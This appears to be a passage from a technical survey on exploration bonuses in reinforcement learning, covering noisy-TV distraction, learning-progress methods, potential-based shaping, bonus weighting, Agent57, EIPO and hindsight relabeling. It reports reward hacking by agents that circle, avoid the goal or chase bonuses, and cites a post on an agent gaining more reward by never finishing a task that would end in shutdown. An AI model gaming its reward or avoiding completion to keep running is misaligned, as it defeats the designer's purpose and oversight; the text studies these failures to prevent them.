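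The problem is that the model is tested on the example it has just trained on. Suppose a model predicts a single pixel and moves its prediction a tenth of the way toward each observed value. If the pixel is always white (1) and the prediction starts at 0.5, the error falls from 0.5 to 0.45, then to 0.405 and so on. The bonuses are 0.05, 0.045, 0.0405 and so on, for a total of 0.5. If the pixel is random, each update still reduces the error on the value just observed by a tenth. The model therefore receives an average bonus of 0.05 per observation forever, and after about ten observations its total matches the most it could ever receive from the white pixel.

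In this example, the supposed measure of progress is a tenth of the prediction error, so it attracts the agent to noise in the same way. If the updated model were instead tested on a new observation of the pixel, the average error would be 0.5 both before and after the update, and the average bonus would be zero.

Learning Progress Monitoring, the method of Hou and colleagues, tests the model on fresh observations in this way. It works as follows:

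1. The world model trains only at intervals, so each new observation is a fair test of the current version.
2. A queue stores recent errors, and a second network, the error model, learns from it how large an error the previous version typically made for a given observation and action.
3. The agent's reward is the previous version's expected error minus the current version's actual error, both on a logarithmic scale.

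On pure noise, a single reward may be positive or negative, but the two errors are equal on average. Because of the logarithm, the reward depends on relative improvement. Halving an error earns about 0.69 whether it falls from 20 to 10 or from 0.02 to 0.01, so an agent can earn a bonus by improving predictions that are already good.

Under simplifying assumptions, including noise that follows the same bell curve everywhere, Hou and colleagues prove that the reward is at least proportional to the information gained, and zero if the model has learned nothing. Learning is therefore always rewarded, but the reward could still be too large for some kinds of learning because the proof gives only a lower bound.

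They also compared their method with that of Mavor-Parker and colleagues on pairs of handwritten digits. A zero was always followed by the same zero, and a one by a random digit from two to nine. The learning-progress bonus rewarded both kinds of pair alike from the start and fell to zero after about 150 training steps. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' bonus, which subtracts predicted noise, took about 400 steps to reach zero. Until then it rewarded the two kinds of pair differently, so an agent could have been drawn to the random ones.

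*Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) argues that the usual signed formula for learning progress can be suboptimal, and that the size of the change in error should count whatever its direction. If the rules of a familiar room suddenly change, the agent's error there rises. A signed measure treats this as negative progress and discourages the agent from returning, although the room has become worth studying again. But absolute values make noise harder to ignore, because chance fluctuations in the error no longer cancel out.

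An agent rewarded for learning can also keep earning reward by relearning what it has forgotten. Suppose that training in room A lowers its model's error there from 10 to 5 but raises the error in room B from 5 to 10, and that training in B does the reverse. An agent that keeps switching rooms earns 5 on every visit, though its model never gets better overall. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) suggest rewarding the agent only when its model exceeds its best accuracy so far on a fixed set of test cases, so that relearning something forgotten earns nothing.

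### Curiosity-Critic and the noise floor

Bhaskara and Wang start from the error on everything the agent has visited, since the purpose of exploring is to end up with an accurate model. Suppose the model's error on some step is 10 at the time of the visit, and later training reduces it to 8, then 5, then 3. The improvements are 2, 3 and 2, and they add up to 7, the first error minus the last. The intermediate values cancel, so the agent could receive the whole amount at the time of the visit if it knew where the error would end up. When later rewards count as much as present ones, adding this up over all the steps gives a simple bonus:

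bonus = current error − error that will remain after training

The remaining error is the noise floor. It isn't known in advance, so Curiosity-Critic trains a second network, the critic, to predict it. After each update of the world model, the critic learns from the error remaining on the latest step. Any single value is unreliable, but the critic averages over many visits and similar places. Its task is also easier than the world model's, since it needs to learn only how unpredictable a place is.

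Raw prediction error is the special case where the floor is zero everywhere, and one-step improvement is the case where the floor is a single measurement. The floor also includes error from patterns that are too complicated for this particular network to learn. The output of a computer's random number generator therefore counts as noise, which is sensible for an agent that will never work out the rule behind it.

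If the critic sets the floor too low for a noisy place, the bonus stays high, the agent keeps going back, and the extra visits correct the estimate. A floor set too high for a learnable place goes uncorrected because the agent has no reason to return. The method also does not fully deal with forgetting, because the error in a forgotten place rises above the floor and the agent earns a bonus there again.

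### A grid that is half noise

Bhaskara and Wang tested these bonuses on a 30 × 30 grid. Each of the 450 cells in the left half shows a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and neighbouring cells have related patterns. Each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern at every visit. The world model receives the agent's row and column and predicts the pattern there. Its best prediction for a random pattern is 0.5 for every pixel, which gives an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07.

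The agent starts on the noisy side of the border and moves one cell at a time for 35,000 steps. It receives no task reward. Its score is the model's final average error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs. Lower is better, so an agent that spends its time watching noise will score badly.

| Bonus | Final error on learnable cells | Share of late steps in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
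| Raw prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| RND, given the patterns | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit count | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random walk) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| RND, given the positions | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Learned noise floor, lookup table | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Learned noise floor, neural critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| True noise floor (oracle) | 1.74 | 95.3% |

The agent rewarded for raw error had stopped visiting the learnable half by step 15,000. Its final error was 7.11, about what a model would get by predicting 0.5 for every pixel, so it had learned essentially nothing useful. The oracle knew the true noise floor of every cell, so its result shows how well the method could do with a perfect critic. The neural critic came close to that result. Its estimate for the noisy cells was within 5% of the true value by step 400, long before the world model had learned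 the patterns.

Rewarding one-step improvement worked much better than rewarding raw error but worse than giving no bonus at all. Part of the reason is the flaw in the pixel example. An update on a random pattern makes the model better at that pattern, and the agent is rewarded for this even though the pattern will never come back. Real updates are more erratic than those in the example, and a single one can greatly reduce the error on any cell, learnable or not. Bhaskara and Wang also replaced negative rewards with zero, so an update that increased the error did not offset one that happened to reduce it. As a result, the agent spent only 14.6% of its early steps in the learnable half.

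A random walk doesn't make this mistake, and the grid suits it well because the learnable half is next to the starting point and no walls block the way. Bhaskara and Wang warn that random walking would be far less competitive in a maze. So the result shows that a misleading measure of progress can be worse than none, but not that one-step improvement is generally worse than random behaviour.

Time spent in the learnable half doesn't fully explain how much an agent learned. Bhaskara and Wang blame the visit count's poor result on the time it kept spending on noise, but the random walker spent more time on noise and still learned far more. The lookup-table critic and one-step improvement had almost the same share of late steps in the learnable half, yet their final errors were 1.91 and 2.94. When an agent visits and which cells it chooses probably matter too.

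Separating what is learnable from what is random is unusually easy in the grid, because each cell is entirely one or the other and the critic receives the agent's exact position. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the method on games or simulated robots. A single game screen can contain both something random, such as a flickering torch, and something learnable, such as an unfamiliar door.

### What protection from noise costs

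Hou and colleagues tested Learning Progress Monitoring in more varied settings, including a version of MountainCar, in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. The agent could not reach new bins while the car was frozen. The table gives the average over five runs. EDT and EME are bonuses that reward differences between states.

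| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Error minus predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

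When there was noise, Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least coverage and had the highest average. Inverse-dynamics features lost almost all their coverage, as expected when the agent itself triggers the noise. But without noise, four of the six other methods covered more of the valley than Learning Progress Monitoring. All the error is reducible in that case, so comparing two estimated errors filters nothing out and only makes the signal less reliable. The logarithmic scale may also have kept the agent refining its predictions in familiar places.

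Learning Progress Monitoring's lead over ensembles in the noisy version is also uncertain, because it is six percentage points and the method's results had a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs. In a three-room maze with 2,176 possible positions, the method did best in both noisy versions, and EDT was slightly ahead without noise. A designer who expects little randomness may therefore do better with a simpler bonus, but if the environment turns out to be noisy, the agent can miss most of what it would otherwise have explored.

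Hou and colleagues took their idea from research on people, where the evidence is mixed. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 people chose among four guessing games about what monsters like to eat, one of which was random. Models that included learning progress predicted their choices best. Yet participants who had been told to learn as much as possible spent 36.9% of their time on the random game, more than the 25% they would have spent if they had divided their time evenly. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues) found that people stayed longer in an environment when they were making more progress, but that novelty also influenced where they went next. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*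 (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), people searched for money in a network of 61 images, 50 of which formed a region with random connections. Participants who had found only the smallest of three prizes kept returning to the random region and showed no sign of losing interest over four more rounds. A model that seeks novelty reproduced this behaviour. Most of these participants could draw the route to the prize afterwards, so they weren't just lost. People therefore seem to respond to learning progress but can still be drawn to noisy TVs.

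### Learning that does not help the task

All these methods approximate a measure that rewards only real learning. Theorists have studied what an agent with a perfect version of this measure would do. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau proposed an agent with no task reward, whose only goal is to explore its world completely. The original version sought observations it considered improbable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that seeking improbable observations is equivalent to seeking information if the world is deterministic, but that noise distracts the agent if it is not.

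Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, designed an agent that seeks expected information gain instead of surprise. It starts by assigning some probability to every world that a computer program could generate, with more for simpler worlds. They prove that it does not treat noise as information and that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. It also avoids inescapable traps, because getting stuck would end its learning. No real computer can carry out the full calculation, but *AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates the difference in a small grid with a source of noise next to the starting point. Two agents that sought improbable observations stayed to watch the noise, while the one that sought information ignored it and explored.

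An agent rewarded for learning avoids the noisy-TV problem, but it has no reason to do anything except learn. Suppose its world contains a library in which every page shows 100 random black or white squares. Because the pages never change, the agent can learn them, and it gains 100 bits of information the first time it reads each one. Finding out which of eight doors leads to the exit provides only 3 bits. An agent rewarded for information will therefore prefer the library, even though nothing in it helps the agent get out.

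The library is still a milder trap than static. On average, an agent can't gain more information in total than it lacked at the start. Rereading a page teaches it nothing, so it leaves once it has read every page, whereas a surprise bonus for watching static never runs out. But a million pages would keep it busy for a million steps, and a library that grew as fast as the agent could read would keep it there forever. An open-ended environment may resemble such a library because it keeps producing new things to learn.

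Practical methods have some accidental protection, because a small network may be unable to memorise random pages. Its error then won't fall, and a bonus for learning progress will fade. But the agent can still earn the bonus from useless material that follows patterns the network can learn. For example, a game could generate endless new wallpaper designs, each with a simple rule, and the agent would make real progress on every one.

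Lidayan and colleagues define what the bonus leaves out. The value of information is the extra task reward that an ideally rational agent could expect because of what it has learned:

value of information = best expected return with the information − best expected return without it

Facts from a television programme have no value if they can't help the agent earn more reward. Searching an empty part of a maze does have value, because it leaves less of the maze to search. Another example is a caterpillar that has hatched on an adequate food plant and could spend energy checking a nearby bush, which has a 10% chance of being better. Checking the bush always resolves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Whether the trip is worthwhile depends on how much the caterpillar's future meals count compared with the next one, which information gain doesn't measure.

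Rewarding an agent for the value of information would require calculating that value. To do this, the agent would have to know how to act optimally with and without each fact, which is harder than the problem the bonus was supposed to help with. Before it receives its first task reward, an agent may also have no evidence about which facts matter. For example, a page of the library could contain the code for the exit. This uncertainty is the best argument for rewarding learning in general, and it is strongest when the agent will later face tasks that nobody has specified. If the task is already known, the designer can at least limit the weight of the learning bonus relative to the task reward.

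## When an exploration bonus outweighs the task reward

Even if an exploration bonus correctly measures novelty or learning, the agent can still neglect the task when exploring yields more total reward. Designers who improve how the bonus is computed still have to decide how much weight to give it.

### How large is too large

Suppose the goal is ten steps away, pays a task reward of 1 and ends the episode. In the other direction is a region so large that every step shows the agent something new. It correctly earns a novelty bonus of 0.05 per step there, multiplied by the bonus weight β. Leaving out any bonus on the way to the goal, the two options are worth the following at a discount factor of 0.99:

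goal = 0.99¹⁰ × 1 ≈ 0.90

exploring = 0.05β × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.05β / 0.01 = 5β

The agent therefore abandons the task once β exceeds about 0.18. It won't explore for a while and then walk to the goal, because that plan's value is a weighted average of 0.90 and 5β, which can't exceed the larger of the two. At β = 0.19, the agent gives up the task to raise its total from 0.90 to 0.95.

The blog post *Goal Hijacking* makes the same comparison in general form and applies it to a small reward for staying active. If the agent shuts down when it finishes the task, these rewards can add up enough that it earns more by never finishing.

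The threshold depends on the distance to the goal and on the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Steps to the goal | Value of the goal | Value of exploring | Agent abandons the task above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.90 | 5β | β = 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 | 5β | β = 0.073 |
| 0.99 | 350 | 0.030 | 5β | β = 0.006 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 0.99 | 50β | β = 0.020 |

The third row uses the goal distance from the Doom maze. An agent is least likely to find distant goals without a bonus, but a bonus also outweighs the reward for those goals most easily. Making the agent value future reward more doesn't help either, because it raises the value of endless exploring far more than the value of a single task reward.

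Much of the conflict arises because reaching the goal ends the episode. If the agent could collect the prize and go on exploring from there, it would lose only ten steps of bonus on the detour, and the threshold would rise from 0.18 to about 1.9. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) includes a small test called "random coin" in which the conflict is unavoidable. An agent has up to 200 steps in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares. Stepping on a coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The task requires the shortest path to the coin, but with a large enough bonus the best policy avoids the coin and visits the other squares.

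β can also be too small. Suppose the agent has found a spot near the start that gives 0.002 of task reward per step, or 0.2 in total, and has not yet found the goal. Exploring gives it more reward, counting the bonus, than staying there only if 5β is greater than 0.2. In this example β has to lie between 0.04 and 0.18, and the designer has to choose it without knowing where the goal is or how much reward it gives.

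### Rewards that cancel out

Hand-written rewards can cause the same problem. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

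*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with a short chain of positions. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step forward, a step forward and a step back earn −1 + 3 − 1 = 1. With no discounting, the agent can repeat this forever and collect more than the reward for reaching the goal.

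The remedy is to take the 3 back when the agent retreats. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to do this in general. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward to a step from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. Ng and colleagues proved that every policy that is best with this extra reward is also best without it, and vice versa. To see why, add up the extra rewards over the agent's path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the usual discounting:

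[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. If the episode ends, the designer can set the potential of the final state to zero. Either way the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the policies keep their ranking and a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

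Suppose the designer gives the distracting region a potential of 5 and everything else a potential of 0. Entering the region gives the agent a bonus of 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. Each further step inside gives 4.95 − 5 = −0.05, and if the agent stays forever, these small losses total −4.95 when discounted to the time of entry. If it leaves at once, it loses 5 on the next step, which also discounts to −4.95, so the total bonus from the visit is zero in either case.

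A reward that always adds up to the same amount can still help, because a learning agent doesn't know the total in advance and learns about the 4.95 first. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* covers agents that learn a Q-value for each action, which is an estimate of the return that follows it. It shows that adding the shaping reward leads to the same updates as starting the agent with estimates based on the potential. The shaping reward therefore acts as a first guess that experience can correct. The ideal guess would be the true value of each state, but if the designer already knew those values, the agent would have little left to learn.

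Ordinary curiosity bonuses don't have this form. They are never negative, so an agent that finds something new each time it goes around a loop gains reward on every lap, and no later penalty cancels it. The BeBold bonus comes close because it is based on the difference in novelty between two neighbouring states, but it replaces negative differences with zero, so they can't cancel the positive ones. Curiosity bonuses also depend on the agent's history, while Φ in the original theorem depends only on the current state.

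Forbes, Gupta and colleagues found a way around both problems in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). Their method can convert a wide range of bonuses into a potential-based form. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains the method intuitively: the agent receives the bonus as usual during the episode, then loses the accumulated total on the last step. A follow-up to the first paper, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), extends the method to a family of conversions. It says an agent cannot "hack" the resulting bonus once it has converged to an optimal policy, which leaves open whether the agent can do so before then. The method also needs episodes that end, because an agent that runs indefinitely has no last step on which to lose the bonus.

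### Scoring what the agent has learned

Lidayan and colleagues also object to cancelling a bonus for information when an episode ends, but their reason is that what the agent learned is still useful in the next episode. They extend potential-based shaping by changing the definition of a state.

In a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), the state includes the agent's position and everything it has observed so far. An agent standing in the same corridor before and after finding a map is therefore in two different states. A learning algorithm is a policy in a BAMDP because it chooses an action for every possible history. The best such policy explores exactly as much as the expected future reward justifies.

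The value of one of these states has two parts: the value of information, which the last section introduced, and the value of opportunity, which is what the state would be worth if the agent had learned nothing. A state one step from a known goal has a high value of opportunity, for example. Common learning algorithms ignore the value of information, and Lidayan and colleagues interpret novelty and curiosity bonuses as attempts to supply it. On this reading, the agent abandons its task because the bonus overestimates the value of information. At β = 1, it assigns a value of 5 to endless new scenery that contributes nothing to the task.

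The potential can now be a score φ for the agent's whole history h, and the bonus is the discounted change in that score:

F = γφ(h after the step) − φ(h before the step)

Lidayan and colleagues prove two results, one of which concerns meta-learning, where an outer training process searches for a good learning algorithm. If the outer process receives a bonus of this form, the algorithm that is best with the bonus is also best without it. No other form guarantees this for every problem. In their test, each learner had ten pulls on two slot machines, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%. To discourage learners from switching too much, they scored the number of pulls on whichever machine paid out first. Used as a potential, this score sped up training and did no lasting harm, but used as a plain bonus, it produced learners that stuck with the bad machine whenever it happened to pay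 first.

The other result covers ordinary reinforcement learning and further assumes that φ never decreases during training and has an upper limit. Within an episode, the terms cancel as before, and only the final score depends on the policy. Because φ cannot rise forever, the amount that any policy can still add to it eventually becomes negligible. From then on, the best policy under the combined reward does the task almost as well as any policy could.

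Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this with 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10. The agent's score is the number of different levers it has tried, and the bonus for each pull is γ times the new score minus the old score, with γ = 0.9. After the agent has tried 50 levers, the bonus is 0.9 × 50 − 50 = −5 for pulling an old one and 0.9 × 51 − 50 = −4.1 for pulling a new one, so the agent has a reason to try new ones. Once it has tried all 100, the bonus is −10 for every pull and no longer affects the choice. The agent settled on the rewarding lever. Another agent, with a bonus for varying its last ten pulls, kept switching between that lever and the others.

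The guarantee doesn't set a time by which it must hold, and it applies to the best policy, which the learning algorithm might not find. It also excludes some of the cases that matter most for open-ended agents. If a world has endless new places, a count of places visited can grow without limit, so the bonus may never stop mattering. The guarantee doesn't cover unmodified prediction error either, because prediction error can go up as well as down.

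A harmless bonus can also fail to help the agent learn. In the Mountain Car task, the agent loses a point per step until the car gets out of the valley. When Lidayan and colleagues rewarded the car's distance from the bottom, the agent learned to keep the car on the slopes and avoid the goal. Turning that distance into a potential in the original sense removed this incentive but did not speed up learning, possibly because the agent lost the reward again whenever the car rolled down. The version that worked used a smoothed record of the farthest distance the car had reached so far in training. Rolling back doesn't lower that record, and the car reached the goal sooner than without a bonus.

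### A weight that suits one game

Most researchers add the bonus to the task reward without using these constructions, and choose β by experiment, often on Montezuma's Revenge. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested how well results from that game carry over to others. They combined several bonuses with the same learning algorithm, tuned them on Montezuma's Revenge, and compared them with an agent that had no bonus and took occasional random actions. They trained every agent for 200 million frames.

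Exploration bonuses helped a lot on Montezuma's Revenge. The agent without a bonus did poorly, while those with bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points, and one using pseudo-counts reached 5,000. On the other games known for difficult exploration, the bonuses made no visible difference, except in Gravitar, where the agent without a bonus did significantly better than the rest. On games where exploration is easy, pseudo-counts did worse than random actions in all but one game, despite their success on Montezuma's Revenge. Random network distillation (RND) and inverse-dynamics curiosity only matched random actions.

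Taïga and colleagues suggest that the bonuses did harm by "skewing the reward landscape". But they tuned other settings along with β, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the weight. Their RND agent also lacked some techniques that were critical to the original's high score, and they trained agents for 200 million frames, about a tenth of what some exploration studies use. The results are good evidence that success on Montezuma's Revenge is a poor predictor of success on other games, but weaker evidence about what each bonus could achieve with more training.

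### Lowering the weight over time

A simple remedy is to start with a large β and reduce it during training. In the first example, the best policy switches from exploring to pursuing the goal when β falls below 0.18. This works if the agent has found the goal by then, but otherwise the bonus disappears while the agent still needs it to find the goal.

In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) found that steadily lowering the exploration bonus's weight worked better than keeping it constant in tests on 61 Atari games. But a fixed schedule can't suit every game. In Carnival, their own method, which adjusts the weight automatically, improved late in training just as it increased the bonus's weight.

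### Separate policies for exploring and for the task

Another approach is to let one policy explore and another do the task. In *Never Give Up*, Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) trained a single network to represent many policies, each with its own bonus weight β.

One policy gives the exploration bonus zero weight (β = 0), so it learns only from the task reward. All the policies train on shared experience, so if an exploring policy comes across the goal, the task policy can learn how to reach it, even though the exploring policy's own rewards might favor avoiding it. Policies with a large bonus also have lower discount factors, which limits the total value of an endless stream of small bonuses.

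In practice, the policies interfered with each other because they shared a network, which had to produce very different values for the same situation depending on the policy. On the random-coin test, the task policy had more trouble finding the coin as the researchers increased the largest β in the family, even though its own β stayed at zero. In the Atari game Surround, where capturing the opponent scores a point and restarts the round, Never Give Up did no better than random play.

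Agent57, the successor, uses one network to estimate future task reward and another to estimate future bonus. This made the task policy on random coin much less sensitive to β and brought the score on Surround close to the maximum. Agent57 also chooses which policy to run in each episode. A simple selection procedure tracks the recent task reward from 32 combinations of β and discount factor, and favours those that have done well. It ignores bonuses, so collecting them doesn't make a policy more likely to be chosen.

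No single value of β, the weight on the exploration bonus, would have suited all the games. In Hero, the procedure generally chose a large β throughout training, while in Gravitar, Beam Rider and some other games it started with exploratory policies and moved to task-oriented ones.

Agent57 was the first learning agent to score above the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set, compared with 51 for Never Give Up. The exploration bonus explains only part of this result. Badia and colleagues also gave the selection procedure to an agent with no bonus, letting it choose only the discount factor, and that agent passed the benchmark on 54 games. Agent57 passed the benchmark on the first 51 games within 5 billion training frames but needed 78 billion for the last one, Skiing.

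### Making the bonus answer to the task

The method of Chen and colleagues, called Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), adds a condition. The agent may maximise the combined reward, but only with a policy that earns as much task reward as the best possible task policy. Nobody knows what the best possible policy would earn, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it for comparison. The mixed policy learns from

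(1 + α) · r_task + r_intrinsic

where α grows if the mixed policy earns less task reward than the comparison policy and shrinks if it earns more. The two policies take turns collecting experience, and each learns from what the other has collected. In the first example with β = 1, the agent would return to the goal once α exceeded about 4.5.

Chen and colleagues first tested this in a small maze. A spot at the top gave task reward, and coloured dots along the bottom corridor changed position every episode, which kept the RND bonus high. An agent with the ordinary RND bonus did worse than one with no bonus because the dots distracted it. The EIPO agent did slightly better than both. Its α fell for roughly the first 500,000 steps, while it was exploring, and rose after it had found the task reward. Since the dots moved at random, this was partly a noisy-TV problem. The condition therefore limits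 the damage from a bad bonus as well as from one that is too large.

On the 61 Atari games, RND with the single bonus weight that worked best overall had an estimated 49% chance of beating an agent trained on task reward alone, so the bonus brought no consistent benefit. EIPO had an estimated 65% chance of beating the task-reward agent and a 59% chance of beating the method with the falling weight.

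On a smaller set of games, EIPO still did better than agents whose ordinary bonus weight was tuned separately for each game. The best weights were hard to predict. In James Bond, for example, which researchers consider easy to explore, a large weight worked better than a small one. In the games where the RND bonus helped most, EIPO averaged 436 and a well-tuned RND agent averaged 427, but the uncertainty was far larger than the difference.

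The condition requires only as much task reward as the comparison policy has learned to earn. If neither policy has found the goal, both earn zero and the condition has no effect, which is reasonable while the agent is still searching. But if both have learned to collect only a small reward, the mixed policy can meet the condition without finding the larger one. EIPO also worked less consistently with inverse-dynamics curiosity than with RND. Chen and colleagues suggest that its settings, such as the starting value of α, may depend on the bonus, in which case EIPO still needs some tuning.

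### When a different reward serves the designer better

The argument so far applies to an agent that always finds the best policy, for which any change in that policy is harmful. Real agents have limited memory, foresight and time to learn, so a reward that changes the best policy may still help them. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues separate the measure the designer uses to judge an agent from the reward the agent learns from. They define the optimal reward as the one that leads a given agent to score highest, on average, on the designer's measure. Because that measure is itself a candidate reward, the optimal reward can never do worse than using the measure directly.

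Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions in a grid with two boxes. Food was available only for a moment after the agent opened a closed box, and the designer's measure was the amount eaten. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward function gave −0.05 in most situations where the agent was hungry but only −0.01 when a box was just opening, so the agent played with the boxes while they were still empty. By the time the food arrived, it had learned where the boxes were and how to open them, and it ate more over its lifetime than an agent rewarded only for eating. Some other reward functions led agents to keep the boxes open even more of the time, but those agents didn't stop to eat.

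Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, studied which limitations such a reward can make up for. In one experiment, an agent looked for worms in three dead-end corridors. The agent could see a worm only when standing on it and could not remember which corridors it had checked. Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions the agent had not taken recently in its current position, and searched for the best weights.

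| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 |
| Rewarded for eating and for neglected actions | 0.0745 |
| Able to track where the worm might be | 0.1153 |

The best weight on the exploration bonus was about 6.7 times the weight on eating. This kept the agent moving through the corridors, where it came across worms, though a bonus this large would look dangerous in the first example. Lowering the weight to zero over time would have been a mistake because new worms kept appearing in unknown places, so the agent always needed to keep exploring.

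The best bonus can be the opposite of a curiosity bonus. In another experiment, the agent could not distinguish between two positions in a dark room and kept failing to find its way through. The best reward penalised the agent for going where its model made errors, so it took the long way round. It ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 for an agent rewarded only for eating and 0.0903 for the best agent that avoids the room. A bonus for prediction error would have encouraged it to enter the room.

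Finding such a reward takes many trial lifetimes, each scored on the designer's measure. Sorg, Singh and Lewis's *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* presents a method that needs less computation and adjusts the reward while the agent is learning, but it still needs a measure to optimize. In an open-ended setting, where nobody has specified the later tasks, there may be no such measure.

The right reward also depends on how capable the agent is. Sorg and colleagues varied how many steps ahead an agent could plan in the corridors, this time with the worms visible. The bonus helped at intermediate planning depths, sometimes as much as planning two more steps ahead did. With eight or more steps, the agent could plan a route to any worm, and no other reward did better than one given only for eating.

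## Hindsight relabeling, which counts failures as successes at other goals

Like an exploration bonus, hindsight relabeling gives an agent something to learn from while the task reward is out of reach, but it gets this signal from failed attempts. When the agent tries to reach one goal and ends up somewhere else, it stores the attempt as a success at reaching that other place. The agent measures its progress by its recorded successes, most of which can be at goals that nobody asked for.

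*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method with the example of a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. A standard learning algorithm learns little from the miss, although the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

### How the replay works

The method needs a policy that takes the goal as an input. It also needs an off-policy learning algorithm, which is one that can learn from actions the agent chose for a different purpose. Training repeats these steps:

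1. The system picks a goal g, such as a spot on a table to which a robot arm should push a box, and the agent acts towards g for one episode.
2. The system stores each transition (the state, the action and the next state) together with g. The reward is 0 if the next state satisfies g and −1 otherwise.
3. It picks some goals that the agent reached later in the same episode. A function m(s), supplied by the designer, returns a goal that state s satisfies. For the box, m(s) is simply the box's position.
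4. It stores a copy of the transition for each of these goals, with the reward recomputed for the new goal.
5. The learning algorithm trains on a random mix of originals and copies.

Changing the goal afterwards makes sense because the goal affects which actions the agent takes, but not what those actions do. The same push would have slid the box the same way whatever the agent was trying to do.

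In the first test, the agent had to turn one row of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time. A row of 50 bits has about 10¹⁵ possible states, so the agent would practically never reach the target by accident. A standard algorithm solved the task for rows of up to 13 bits, and with relabeling it solved rows of up to 50. Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that a novelty bonus would not help, because the agent already visits many different states and there are too many to explore.

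They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, to slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and to pick up a box and hold it in the air. The learning algorithm solved none of these tasks on its own, and adding a count bonus produced some progress only on sliding. With relabeling, it solved all three almost perfectly. A reward for getting the object closer to the goal failed on every task, with or without relabeling. In some of those runs, the arm learned not to touch the box, because pushing it the wrong way reduced its reward.

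The method performed best when it made four or eight relabeled copies of each transition. With more than eight, performance fell because too few of the records still had the original goal. On a physical robot, the policy for picking up a box succeeded in two of five trials. After the researchers retrained it with noise added to its observations, it succeeded in all five.

### A door that leads to two rooms

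Blier and Ollivier (2021) proved in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* that hindsight relabeling is unbiased in deterministic environments, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, provided the agent can reach every goal from every starting state. Unbiased means that the training updates, on average, move the agent's value estimates in the right direction and leave them unchanged once they are correct. When outcomes depend on chance, the method can settle on the wrong values.

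Suppose a door leads to room A with probability 0.3 and otherwise to room B. The agent has gone through it 20 times, ten times when the system asked for A and ten times when it asked for B. Each trip produced one real record and four relabeled copies for the room the agent actually reached. On average, the records for goal A look like this:

| Records labeled A | Number | Successes |
|---|---|---|
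| Real attempts to reach A | 10 | 3 |
| Relabeled copies | 24 | 24 |
| Total | 34 | 27 |

The 24 copies come from six arrivals in A, three of which happened when the goal was B. The estimated chance that the door leads to A is therefore 27/34, or about 0.79, but the true chance is 0.3.

Suppose there is also a corridor that always leads to A but takes 35 steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, the corridor is worth about 0.70. The agent prefers the door, so it reaches A 30% of the time when it could have reached A every time.

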